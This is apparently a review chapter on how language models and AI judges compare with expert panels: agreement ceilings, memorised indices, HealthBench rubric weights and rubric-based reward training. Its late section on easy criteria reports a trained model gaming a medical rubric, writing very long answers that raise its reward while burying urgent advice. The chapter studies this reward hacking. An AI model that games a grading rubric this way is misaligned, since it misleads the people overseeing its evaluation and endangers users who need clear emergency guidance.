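Several systems have agreed with the experts' average better than the experts agreed with one another. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) compared an automated scorer with about 80 trained raters of English learners' fluency. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared an AI judge with 16 experts. The table lists these results with those of Jin and colleagues. The ceilings in the last three rows come from applying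 the Spearman–Brown formula to the published agreement between experts. The studies use different statistics, so the comparisons are rough.

| Study | Experts | Agreement between two experts | System's correlation with the experts' average | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uehara | About 80 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* | 16 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
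| Jin and colleagues, resistance to misuse | 3 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Jin and colleagues, harm | 3 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Of the four judges, the one with the second-lowest correlation exceeded the agreement among its experts by the widest margin, because those experts hardly agreed. Jin and colleagues' judge had more room for improvement than their claim implies. On a 100-point scale, it also scored 23.8 points higher than the experts on resistance and 18.4 points higher on harm.

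In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) provide a counterexample that uses choices instead of scores. They showed ten pairs of AI-written research reports to 50 people with relevant expertise, five for each pair, and asked which report was better. An AI judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgements, while two experts agreed with each other on 58%. The judge also matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

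A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose each expert has a 70% chance of choosing the report that most experts would prefer. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always chose the more popular report would agree with a single expert 70% of the time and with the majority of five experts about 84% of the time. All three figures are close to what Artiles and colleagues found. Ten pairs is a small sample, though, and the 95% interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so its lead over the experts could be due to chance.

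The mistaken belief that agreement between annotators sets a ceiling on a model's performance has lasted for years despite evidence against it. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) report that Boguslav and Cohen had already found 20 systems that beat the agreement between human annotators, but the claim kept appearing in papers and university lectures. They therefore simulated two annotators who sorted items into two classes with some randomness, and trained a simple model on their labels. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, the annotators scored 0.16 with each other and the model scored about 0.35 with them. The model did worse than the annotators only when it lacked enough of the information they used. Richie and colleagues suggest that people believe in the ceiling partly because when annotators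 agree less with each other, a model also tends to agree less with them.

A system that agrees with experts more often than they agree with one another isn't necessarily superhuman. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests AI ratings of scientific figures, the system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two human raters came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper warns against comparing these percentages, because an average is easier to match than another person's rating.

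A fairer test compares the system with a single expert who tries to match the others' average. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) did this with four people who labelled 168 images. Each correlated with the average of the other three at 0.59 to 0.66, and the AI judge correlated with the average of all four at 0.70. An average of four is slightly easier to match than an average of three, but by the formulas above, that difference would add only about 0.02 to a typical person's figure, so the judge still scores higher than any of the four people.

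The formula has limits when experts disagree about values. Uto defines a true score as the average that a whole population of raters would give, so the formula counts every departure from that average as error. But an expert who gives mortality twice the usual weight hasn't made a mistake. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, objects more generally to treating differences between people's labels as noise around a single truth. If a panel has two opposed camps, the system closest to the ceiling best reproduces a compromise, which may be a ranking that no expert holds.

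The formula also requires experts to make their errors independently. The experts in Narayanan's study rated the summaries twice, and the second time they could see one another's first ratings. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that rise may have come from correcting oversights and some from following a confident colleague, but both would appear in the formula as greater reliability. Nobody can calculate a ceiling for the British drug panel of 2010, because it decided its scores in open discussion and there are no separate scores from each member.

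### Recalling the index

Like the V-Dem codes, a published drug ranking may be in a model's training data, and the model may reproduce some or all of it from memory. The ceiling of 0.93 assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the experts', which would no longer hold. A model that had memorised the six experts' average would correlate with it at 1, because it would also reproduce the errors that remain after averaging.

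A correlation well above the ceiling is therefore a warning sign. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly argues that a trained classifier that does better than a reasonable model of a human may have learned the noise in a dataset instead of getting better at the task. A small excess can be chance, as Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) note about their own ceilings in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*. A correlation below the ceiling doesn't rule out recall, since a model can remember a ranking imperfectly.

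Recalled agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the model would have given the same answer if the panel had been wrong. Suppose a panel says that drug P causes more deaths than drug Q, panels are right about such questions 80% of the time, and the two drugs were equally likely to be the deadlier one before the panel judged them. The next table shows how confident a reader should be in the panel's answer after a model agrees with it, if the model is also right 80% of the time when it judges for itself.

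| How the system reached its answer | Chance it agrees if the panel is right | Chance it agrees if the panel is wrong | Chance the panel is right, given that it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged independently | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Equally likely to have judged or recalled | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Recalled the panel's answer | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Agreement from the system most likely to agree is no evidence that the panel ranked the two drugs correctly, because that system would have repeated the panel's order even if it had been a misprint.

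Independence is a matter of degree. A model that never saw the index may have been trained on the same death records and medical papers that the panel read, and any errors in those sources could affect both. A second human panel could share those errors too. But a second reader who works from the evidence, rather than copying the first reader's conclusion, can notice that the first misread it.

Several systems may also agree with one another because they share a source or a tendency. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. Their agreement on how comprehensive the reasoning was reached 0.41, compared with 0.09 for three human annotators. Yet each AI judge's ratings correlated with the humans' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the AI judges were following a shared pattern. The low correlations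 are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because when humans agree at only 0.09, the highest correlation with their average that could be expected is very roughly 0.5. But three judges that share a tendency clearly shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

Agreement on weights confirms less, even when it is independent. If a model with no exposure to the British index also gave economic cost twice the weight of drug-related mortality, this would show only that the model's weights reflect priorities similar to the panel's, not that those priorities are correct.

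A system that accurately recalls the panel's scores is enough for someone who only wants to know what the panel published. But a health ministry that has adopted the panel's weights and wants to rate a drug the panel never scored needs a system that can apply those weights to it, and agreement on the drugs the panel did score doesn't show that a system can do this.

Researchers can test for this with items that no index covers, or by changing the facts about a familiar item. In the four-item example, P ranks first when its second score is 100 and falls below Q when that score is 80. A researcher could tell a system to weight the criteria equally and assume new data have lowered P's second score to 80. A system that works from the criteria would then rank Q first, while one that repeats the published ranking would still rank P first.

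## Language models compared with expert judgements

Researchers have compared language models with experts on drug harm, democracy, press freedom and medical need. Some asked the model for one overall rating per item, which depends on the model's weights but doesn't reveal them. Others asked about one criterion at a time, then either compared the answers without weights or applied the same weights to the model's answers and the experts'.

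### One overall rating for each drug

Näslund and colleagues surveyed 110 final-year medical students at Umeå University in Sweden in autumn 2023. The students rated how harmful 28 substances are to the people who take them, from 1 (completely harmless) to 10 (extremely harmful). They also ranked seven classes of drugs by harm to society, once for Sweden and once for the world. The researchers pasted the same survey into ChatGPT (GPT-4) and collected 40 sets of answers.

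Both the students and ChatGPT rated heroin, crack and fentanyl most harmful, but they disagreed about alcohol. The four most recent panels in the comparison all ranked alcohol fourth for harm to users. ChatGPT's ratings put it fifth, level with amphetamines, and the students' ratings put it tenth. ChatGPT was also closer to the panels on psychedelics, with magic mushrooms, DMT and LSD at the bottom of its list. The students thought snus (a Swedish tobacco product), laughing gas and cannabis were the least harmful.

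These ranks come from different lists of drugs, so they are only roughly comparable. The British panel, for example, didn't score fentanyl. Without fentanyl, alcohol would tie for fourth in ChatGPT's ratings and come ninth in the students'. The comparison also depends on the choice of experts. Näslund and colleagues note that the students' ratings of alcohol agreed better with the German surveys of physicians and patients than with the panels.

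The survey defined harm to users by listing effects such as death, addiction and loss of property, but it had only one rating per drug for all of them, so the answers can't show how ChatGPT weighed those effects. The comparison also didn't test the most disputed weights in the drug rankings, those between harm to users and harm to others, because the survey had separate questions for the two and nobody combined the answers.

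Näslund and colleagues conclude that the similarity between ChatGPT's ratings and the panels' isn't evidence that ChatGPT could replace the panels. ChatGPT's earlier answers stayed visible within each of the five conversations, so the 40 sets are not 40 independent judgements. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's low ratings for psychedelics may come from published expert assessments, including those by the panels in the comparison. They also think ChatGPT may miss local conditions. It and the students ranked the seven drug classes identically for the world but differently for Sweden.

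### How V-Dem builds a democracy index

V-Dem combines its experts' answers with a statistical model that treats each answer as a noisy report of the country's true level on the question. The model estimates how high that level must be before each expert moves up a category, so a 2 from a strict expert can count for as much as a 3 from a lenient one. It gives less weight to experts whose answers fit poorly with the others'. The result is one value per question, country and year, which V-Dem calls an indicator.

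V-Dem then combines related indicators. Media bias, for example, is one of several indicators in an index of freedom of expression. V-Dem combines them with factor analysis, which takes its weights from how the indicators correlate. According to V-Dem's codebook, the electoral democracy index combines freedom of expression (X) with elected officials (E), suffrage (S), clean elections (C) and freedom of association (A), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

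index = ½ (E × S × C × A × X) + ½ (E/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + X/4)

The first half is a product of the five scores, so one very low score pulls the index down even if the other four are high. The second half is a weighted average.

Suppose two countries both score 1 for elected officials and suffrage. The first scores 0.9 for clean elections and association but 0.3 for expression, and the second scores 0.7 for all three. Their weighted averages are both 0.775, but the products of their scores are 0.24 and 0.34. Averaging the two figures for each country ranks the second higher, at 0.56 against 0.51. Someone who gave expression very little weight could rank the first higher.

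If a language model reproduced every indicator perfectly, V-Dem's formula would still rank the second country first, whatever weights the model would have chosen. Comparing indicators therefore does not test the weights.

### Language models as democracy coders

Weidmann and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 to answer 54 of V-Dem's questions about 171 countries in 2023. They used V-Dem's own wording and gave the models no examples. For each country, they correlated each model's answers with V-Dem's values across the 54 questions. These correlations averaged 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama-3.1.

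Because each correlation covers only one country, the averages don't show whether the models rank countries correctly. If a model scored Denmark one point too low on every question and Libya one point too high, its correlation would be perfect for both countries, but it would understate the gap between them by two points. Some of the agreement may also come from patterns in the questions that most countries share. If most countries score higher on some questions than on others, a model that gave every country the same set of scores, following that pattern, would still get a positive correlation for most of them.

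GPT-4o gave lower scores than the experts for about 80% of countries, and Llama gave higher scores for 97%. The models' scores differed most from the experts' where the experts disagreed most with each other. The standard deviation of the experts' ratings averaged about 0.25 for Switzerland and Denmark but about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Weidmann and colleagues think the models may have less information about poorer and less democratic countries. Another likely reason is that Denmark is near the top of most scales, which leaves little room for scores to differ.

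Averaging the two models' scores reduced the mean difference from the experts to about 0.1. This worked only because one model's scores were more pessimistic than the experts' and the other's were more optimistic, which researchers couldn't have known without the experts' codes.

*JEV versus LLMs* repeated the test in September 2026 with 53 of the indicators and three newer models. JEV is a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, GPT-6 Luna is a cheap OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B is a small model with public weights. The table also gives new calculations for the two older models. Its last column covers only codes that had changed since 2022.

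| Model | Average correlation | Mean difference | Exact matches | Exact matches on changed codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% |

The newer models came closer to the experts' level, but only JEV had a higher correlation than GPT-4o. Much stronger models existed by then, and GPT-6 Luna and Qwen ran with reasoning switched off, so these figures don't show the best that language models could do. JEV gives a probability for each answer, and its correlation rises to 0.75 if researchers average the points on the scale, weighted by those probabilities, instead of taking the most likely answer.

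### Agreement on levels and on changes

Countries also change over time, and a model can get the long-term trend right without knowing when the changes happened. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, had four models score the power of civil society and of the state in 12 countries, from 0 to 10 for each decade. Songhori then compared Claude Opus 4.8's scores with two V-Dem measures, using both the scores and their decade-to-decade changes. The table shows the Spearman correlations for five of the countries and the median for all 12.

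| Country | Society, levels | Society, changes | State, levels | State, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| France | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| United Kingdom | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| United States | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| DR Congo | 0.46 | −0.30 | 0.52 | −0.21 |
| Median of 12 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

If both sets of scores show civil society growing stronger over two centuries, their levels will correlate even when the model has most of the dates wrong. Comparing changes is therefore a better test, and for most countries the model did worse on changes than on levels.

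Low agreement doesn't always mean the model was wrong. V-Dem scores American civil society as high and nearly flat for the whole period, so there is little variation to correlate with. Its state measure covers only authority over territory and is close to the maximum for most established states, even Iran in the 1880s. The model scored a broader idea of state power, including how far the state reaches into society, so it and V-Dem were partly measuring different things.

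As in the drug study, the model gave one overall score for each quantity, so its weights stay hidden.

### Press freedom with the index's own weights

Reporters Without Borders bases its World Press Freedom Index mainly on a questionnaire for journalists, researchers and human rights defenders. In *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025) put the 117 questions to six language models for each of 180 countries. They converted the answers to scores from 0 to 100 and used the index's formula to combine them.

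That formula averages the questions within each of five categories and then averages the categories. The political category has 33 questions and the safety category has 12, so one safety question counts for 0.2/12 = 1.7% of the total and one political question for 0.2/33 = 0.6%. The weights were the same for the models and the experts, so any gap between their scores must come from their answers or from some data on attacks on journalists that the researchers left out. The design can't show whether a model would have given safety that much weight.

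On average, all six models rated press freedom lower than the experts did, by between 5.6 points (DeepSeek) and about 17 points (ChatGPT). Five of the six also rated their developer's home country higher than their other ratings would predict. DeepSeek, for example, scored most countries below the index but scored China almost 20 points above it.

Loaiza and colleagues also found that the models underrated free countries the most. For every 10 extra points on the index, a model's score fell about 2.5 points further behind. They suggest that journalists and citizens in free countries can openly criticise the government and report violations of press freedom, so the training data contain more negative coverage of those countries. That may be true, but the pattern could arise without it. If we regress the gap between a model's score and the index on the index, the slope is

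slope = r × SD(model) / SD(index) − 1

where r is the correlation between the two. If a model's scores were as spread out as the index's and correlated with them at 0.75, the slope would be −0.25, which is the figure the study found. Random mistakes could produce that correlation, even if the model had no particular tendency to be harsh on free countries.

### Agreement by criterion on medical need

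Every Cure, a charity that looks for new uses for existing drugs, wanted to know which diseases most need better treatment. In *Quantify unmet medical need across the disease landscape*, Sharp, Fragola and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 22,701 diseases from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, then combined the scores using weights that reflect the charity's priorities. Two experts independently scored 40 of the diseases, and a third helped settle their larger disagreements. The table shows how well GPT-4o's ranking of those 40 matched the experts' on each criterion.

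| Criterion | Weight | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Quality-adjusted life years lost | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| How patients take the treatment | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Side effects of treatment | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| How common the disease is | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Cost to patients | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Duration | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Reliability of supply | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| How often patients take the treatment | 0.25 | 0.05 |
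| Whether treatment changes the course of the disease | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Regulatory barriers | 0.25 | −0.08 |

GPT-4o agreed closely with the experts on mortality but hardly at all on whether treatments change the course of a disease, a criterion with the same weight. With only 40 diseases the figures are uncertain, but the 95% intervals are far apart, at 0.72 to 0.93 for mortality and −0.30 to 0.36 for treatment.

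How the team developed its prompts may help explain the low correlations. They revised each prompt, usually several times, to bring GPT-4o's average and spread close to the experts' on 30 of the 40 diseases. Neither target depends on which diseases get the high scores. The prompt about changing the course of a disease met both targets, although the model's ranking was almost unrelated to the experts'.

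In Sharp and colleagues' results, GPT-4o's scores for reliability of supply and for how often patients take the treatment had low correlations with the experts' scores and differed significantly from them in level. Yet they considered GPT-4o's scores suitable for the charity's use, partly on the grounds that no criterion had both problems.

They reported agreement separately for each criterion, so the weights played no part in the comparison. A single correlation for the total scores would have depended on them. As a rough guide, suppose the criteria are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and GPT-4o's scores on one criterion are unrelated to the experts' scores on the others. If ρₖ is the correlation on criterion k, the totals then correlate at

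Σ wₖ²ρₖ / Σ wₖ²

| Weights applied to both sets of scores | Approximate correlation of the totals |
|---|---|
| Every Cure's weights | 0.54 |
| Mortality doubled | 0.67 |
| Changing the course of the disease doubled | 0.32 |

Real criteria correlate, so the true figures would differ. But someone who saw only the 0.54 might think GPT-4o was moderately reliable on every criterion. An organisation that cared most about diseases with no effective treatment would be relying on one of the criteria on which GPT-4o performs worst, and Every Cure is close to being such an organisation.

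### Whether the models recalled the answers

Songhori calls agreement with V-Dem "concurrent consistency" rather than accuracy, because the models were probably trained on V-Dem's data. Sharp and colleagues similarly worry that a model trained on medical literature will reflect that literature's priorities.

Weidmann and colleagues reduced the risk that their two models had seen the codes in training by using a version of V-Dem released after both models' training data ended. But V-Dem had published earlier versions, and most codes stay the same from year to year. Of the 9,041 codes in *JEV versus LLMs*, only 877 had changed since 2022, so a model that repeated the 2022 codes would have matched about 90% of the 2023 ones. The five models matched 46% to 54%, so they clearly weren't just reproducing the dataset, though they may have memorized parts of it or been trained on reports based on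 it.

All five models did worse on the codes that had changed. This could be because they relied on old codes or on a country's old reputation, but it could also be because a country is harder to judge while it is changing. GPT-6 Luna was trained after the 2023 codes became public and GPT-4o before, yet they had the same average correlation.

*JEV versus LLMs* looked for recall in two other tasks. In one, JEV judged which of two European parties was further to the right. The resulting scale's correlation with scores based on party manifestos was 0.62 for parties that a well-known expert survey had placed and 0.47 for parties outside the survey. Recall of the survey would produce such a gap, but most of the omitted parties came from countries the survey hadn't covered that year, and JEV may have less information about them.

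The other task gives some evidence that JEV was not recalling the human codes. Human coders labelled the type of attack in 37,709 terrorist incidents and marked 11% of them "unknown". JEV chose that label for only 0.17% when given just the category names. If it had memorised the codes, it should have used "unknown" about as often as the coders did.

Researchers can also test directly whether a model recalls published results. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave a model a published study's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the size of the effect. It flagged studies where the answer was very close to the published figure, and its results were largely robust to this check. Researchers could ask ChatGPT for the British panel's score for each drug. Correct answers would be a warning sign that it was recalling the scores,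 but wrong answers wouldn't rule out some influence from the published ranking.

Data that has never been online offers a stronger test of whether models are recalling answers. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used models to infer voters' ethnicity from their names and where they lived. Its tests included voters from Alabama and South Carolina, whose voter files have never been posted online, and it concluded that simple recall didn't explain the models' accuracy. Most expert indices don't allow such a test because their scores are public. But Reporters Without Borders doesn't publish its scores for individual questions, so it could check the six models' answers against them.

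### Asking a model for its weights

Comparing weights directly would require a model and a group of people to weight the same criteria. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, built a dataset that could support this comparison. Pairs of law students answered legal questions by choosing criteria, comparing them two at a time and calculating weights. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 sets of annotations because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons were inconsistent.

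Han and colleagues then put their models through the same steps. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the legal questions rose from 73% with ordinary prompts to 82% when several AI agents shared the work, while two other models did worse with some versions of the method. They also compared the models' criteria and final decisions with the students', but models and students could reach the same decisions with different weights.

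Language models' comparisons are often inconsistent. In *CritLens* (2026), only 57.3% of the comparison matrices that a language model generated met the usual standard for consistency. The paper also mentions a model trained on documents about agricultural management, whose assessments correlated at 0.99 with experts'. The model may have learned the experts' priorities from those documents, so the result doesn't show what weights a general chatbot would choose.

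*One for All* (2025) tested language models on evaluating suppliers, with and without the weight of each criterion in the prompt. Worked examples improved the results in both cases, but more so when the prompt included the weights. This suggests that models can make some use of weights they are given, as a ministry that had already chosen its weights would need them to do.

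## Expert-weighted scores as targets for training and ranking

Companies also use expert weights to grade language models' answers and to train new models, using rubrics that list criteria for a good answer and assign points to each. A rubric works like a small composite index for a single question. The best-known case is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025 to test how well chatbots answer health questions.

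### How HealthBench grades an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for the tested model to answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with positive points for things a good answer does and negative points for things it shouldn't do.

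Another language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the formula for one conversation:

score = Σ wⱼzⱼ / (sum of the positive wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the number of points assigned to criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator is the most points an answer could earn. The overall score is the average across conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

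In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a user asks about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding won't stop. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving specific doses of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. Their company's assistant mentioned fluids but gave no doses and didn't tell the user to call for help, so it scored (7 − 10)/25 = −0.12. If it had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. Leaving this out lowered its total by 20 points, although no criterion carries more than 10, because two criteria cover the same advice.

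The effect of a criterion's points also depends on the rest of the rubric. Ten points are two thirds of the available score if the positive criteria total 15, but one sixth if they total 60. Every conversation counts equally in the average, so a physician who adds positive criteria to a rubric reduces the weight of the existing ones. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for prioritising one criterion over another.

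### What physicians checked

OpenAI tested the grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether an answer met a criterion. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro F1, which measures accuracy separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that marked every answer "met" would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, with both rates between 55% and 75%.

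The physicians in this test judged only whether answers met the criteria, not whether a criterion deserved 5 points or 10. So the weights would still be untested even if a grader matched every physician's verdict.

The test also covered only 34 "consensus criteria", which recur across many conversations. Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation, and graders can differ a lot on those. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that another grader, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 on the same test, compared with 0.672 for the physicians themselves. But on the full benchmark, Gemma gave one of OpenAI's models a score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and a third grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave it one 16.3 points higher. Two HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same grader.

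In April 2026 OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' conversations with chatbots. It uses much the same formula but adjusts scores for answer length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 at launch, compared with 43.7 for physicians' written answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

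A low rubric score doesn't necessarily mean a physician gave bad advice. Rubrics give credit for each item an answer mentions, and a physician may leave out things that seem obvious or minor. In Zheng and colleagues' Chinese benchmark, physicians' answers met only 34% of the criteria that other physicians had written. There is also more direct evidence that the models' answers are good. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated answers from the company's newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, higher than answers by other physicians.

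*Position* (2026) checked the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional against medical guidelines. It found that the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. This is good evidence that most of the criteria are medically sound, but it doesn't show how many points each one should be worth.

### How points decide which answer wins

An invented rubric shows how much the points can matter.

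| Criterion | Points | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to seek emergency care | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Asks which medicines the user takes | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends a drug without mentioning its risks | −8 | Met | Not met |

The positive points total 15. Answer 1 scores (10 − 8)/15 = 0.13 and Answer 2 scores 5/15 = 0.33, so Answer 2 ranks higher. If the penalty were −4 instead of −8, Answer 1 would score (10 − 4)/15 = 0.40 and rank higher. The two answers would tie at a penalty of −5.

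The grader's verdicts are the same in both cases. Only the seriousness of the careless drug advice has changed.

Other rubrics set penalties differently. *NPCBench* (2026), a test on a cancer of the nose and throat, gives each question 10 positive points and always deducts 2 for a major error and 1 for a minor one. A major error therefore removes a fifth of the available points, whereas the −8 in the example removes more than half.

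Over thousands of conversations, some of these reversals would cancel out. They wouldn't if someone disagreed with the points in a consistent direction, for example by thinking every safety penalty should be doubled. Even then, the ranking of models would change only if some models received more of those penalties than others.

Zheng and colleagues' results show why a consistent change in weights might have little effect on a ranking. They weighted all criteria equally, and models met 60% of the generic criteria, such as communicating clearly, but only 39% of the case-specific ones. Giving the case-specific criteria more weight would lower every model's score, but the models' order might not change much because the gap was between 15 and 25 points for all 11.

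### Training on rubric scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. For questions without a checkable answer, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the share of a rubric's total weight that an answer earns:

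reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers then set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded pitfalls positively, so an answer earned points for avoiding one.

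They also tried showing a judge model the whole rubric and asking it for one rating from 1 to 10, which left the weighting to the judge. This gave the best results overall. The importance labels made little difference. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with them scored 37.2%, compared with 38.8% for one trained without them. Training on only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their labels.

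*RUBAS* (2026), which trained AI agents to behave safely, also found that the weighting scheme had little effect. It compared fixed weights with weights that a judge model chose for each task. Fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, and the two schemes differed by at most 1 point on usefulness.

The training method may partly explain these results. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt and, in its usual form, divides the difference by the standard deviation. If all the answers meet a criterion, or all fail it, its weight does not affect which answers training favours. If the answers differ on only one criterion, its weight cancels out in the division. Weights can change the order of two answers, like that of two countries in an index, only when each is better than the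 other on some criterion.

When a judge gives each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that a criterion's effect on the average reward is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. If two criteria have equal weights, but the gap is 9 points for a clear one and 3 for a vague one, the clear one has three times the effect.

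When Fan and colleagues corrected for this by using the true labels to give every criterion the same gap, the share of answer groups that one judge model ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 70%. This was partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the random error in the judge's scores. They got better results by limiting how much any one criterion could contribute to the difference between two answers.

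During training, *MetaRubric* (2026) gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model keeps failing. The added weight can reflect how much practice the model needs rather than how important those criteria are. *MetaRubric* limits these changes so that they don't override the rubric's own priorities.

### Earning points on easy criteria

When a score is a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing vital advice by adding things that are easy to say. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this happening when a small model, Qwen3-4B, is trained on medical rubrics. On HealthBench, the model's score on the criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

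After training, the model wrote answers four times as long as it did before. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation. One criterion was that advice to see a doctor should not be buried in a long text.

Training favours easy criteria because the gain from practising a criterion depends on both its points and how much the model can improve. If advice to seek emergency care is worth 10 points and some practice raises the model's chance of giving it correctly from 40% to 45%, the expected gain is 0.5 points. If a reminder to drink water is worth 2 points and the same amount of practice raises its frequency from 20% to 90%, the expected gain is 1.4 points. The emergency advice would have to be worth 28 points to match that, but HealthBench's maximum is 10.

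The researchers could see this incentive before any training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. Rephrasing alone changed the reward by about 1 point.

The reward in this study also treated every negative score as zero, as many rubric rewards do. The haemophilia answer that scored −0.12 would therefore get the same reward as a much more dangerous one, so training couldn't teach the model to prefer the less dangerous answer.

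HealthBench Professional's length adjustment does not appear to solve the problem, since cutting the trained model's answers by 42% did not improve its score on the consensus criteria. Grouping related criteria and giving points only when an answer met all of them did help. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also withholds a group's points if the answer makes a serious mistake such as delaying urgent care, scored 36.8 on the consensus criteria and 35.0 on the specific ones. Both scores were better than the weighted sum's, but the consensus score was still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

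Grouping also has a drawback, because an answer that sends the user to hospital at once but omits one minor detail in the same group gets no points for that group, the same as an answer that never mentions the hospital. Zheng and colleagues instead use a threshold, giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. But every criterion counts equally toward the threshold, so an answer can pass without meeting the most important one.

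Language models, not clinicians, graded the answers in the training study. Without a rubric, the judge model behind these scores still preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of comparisons, and a second judge model preferred them in 94%. For creative and other writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model's answers. The problem seems to be worst when one decision matters far more than the rest of the answer.

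### Weights for the costs of errors

Researchers also need weights when they score AI systems by their mistakes. In *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, Washton and Toma (2026) tested three classifiers that use survey answers to identify people who have misused prescription opioids. The most accurate was right 86.7% of the time but missed 61.5% of the people who had misused them.

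About 11.7% of the people in the survey had misused opioids. Out of 1,000 people, this classifier would miss about 72 cases and raise about 61 false alarms, while a classifier that flagged nobody would miss all 117 cases. The next table shows each classifier's total weighted error under two sets of weights.

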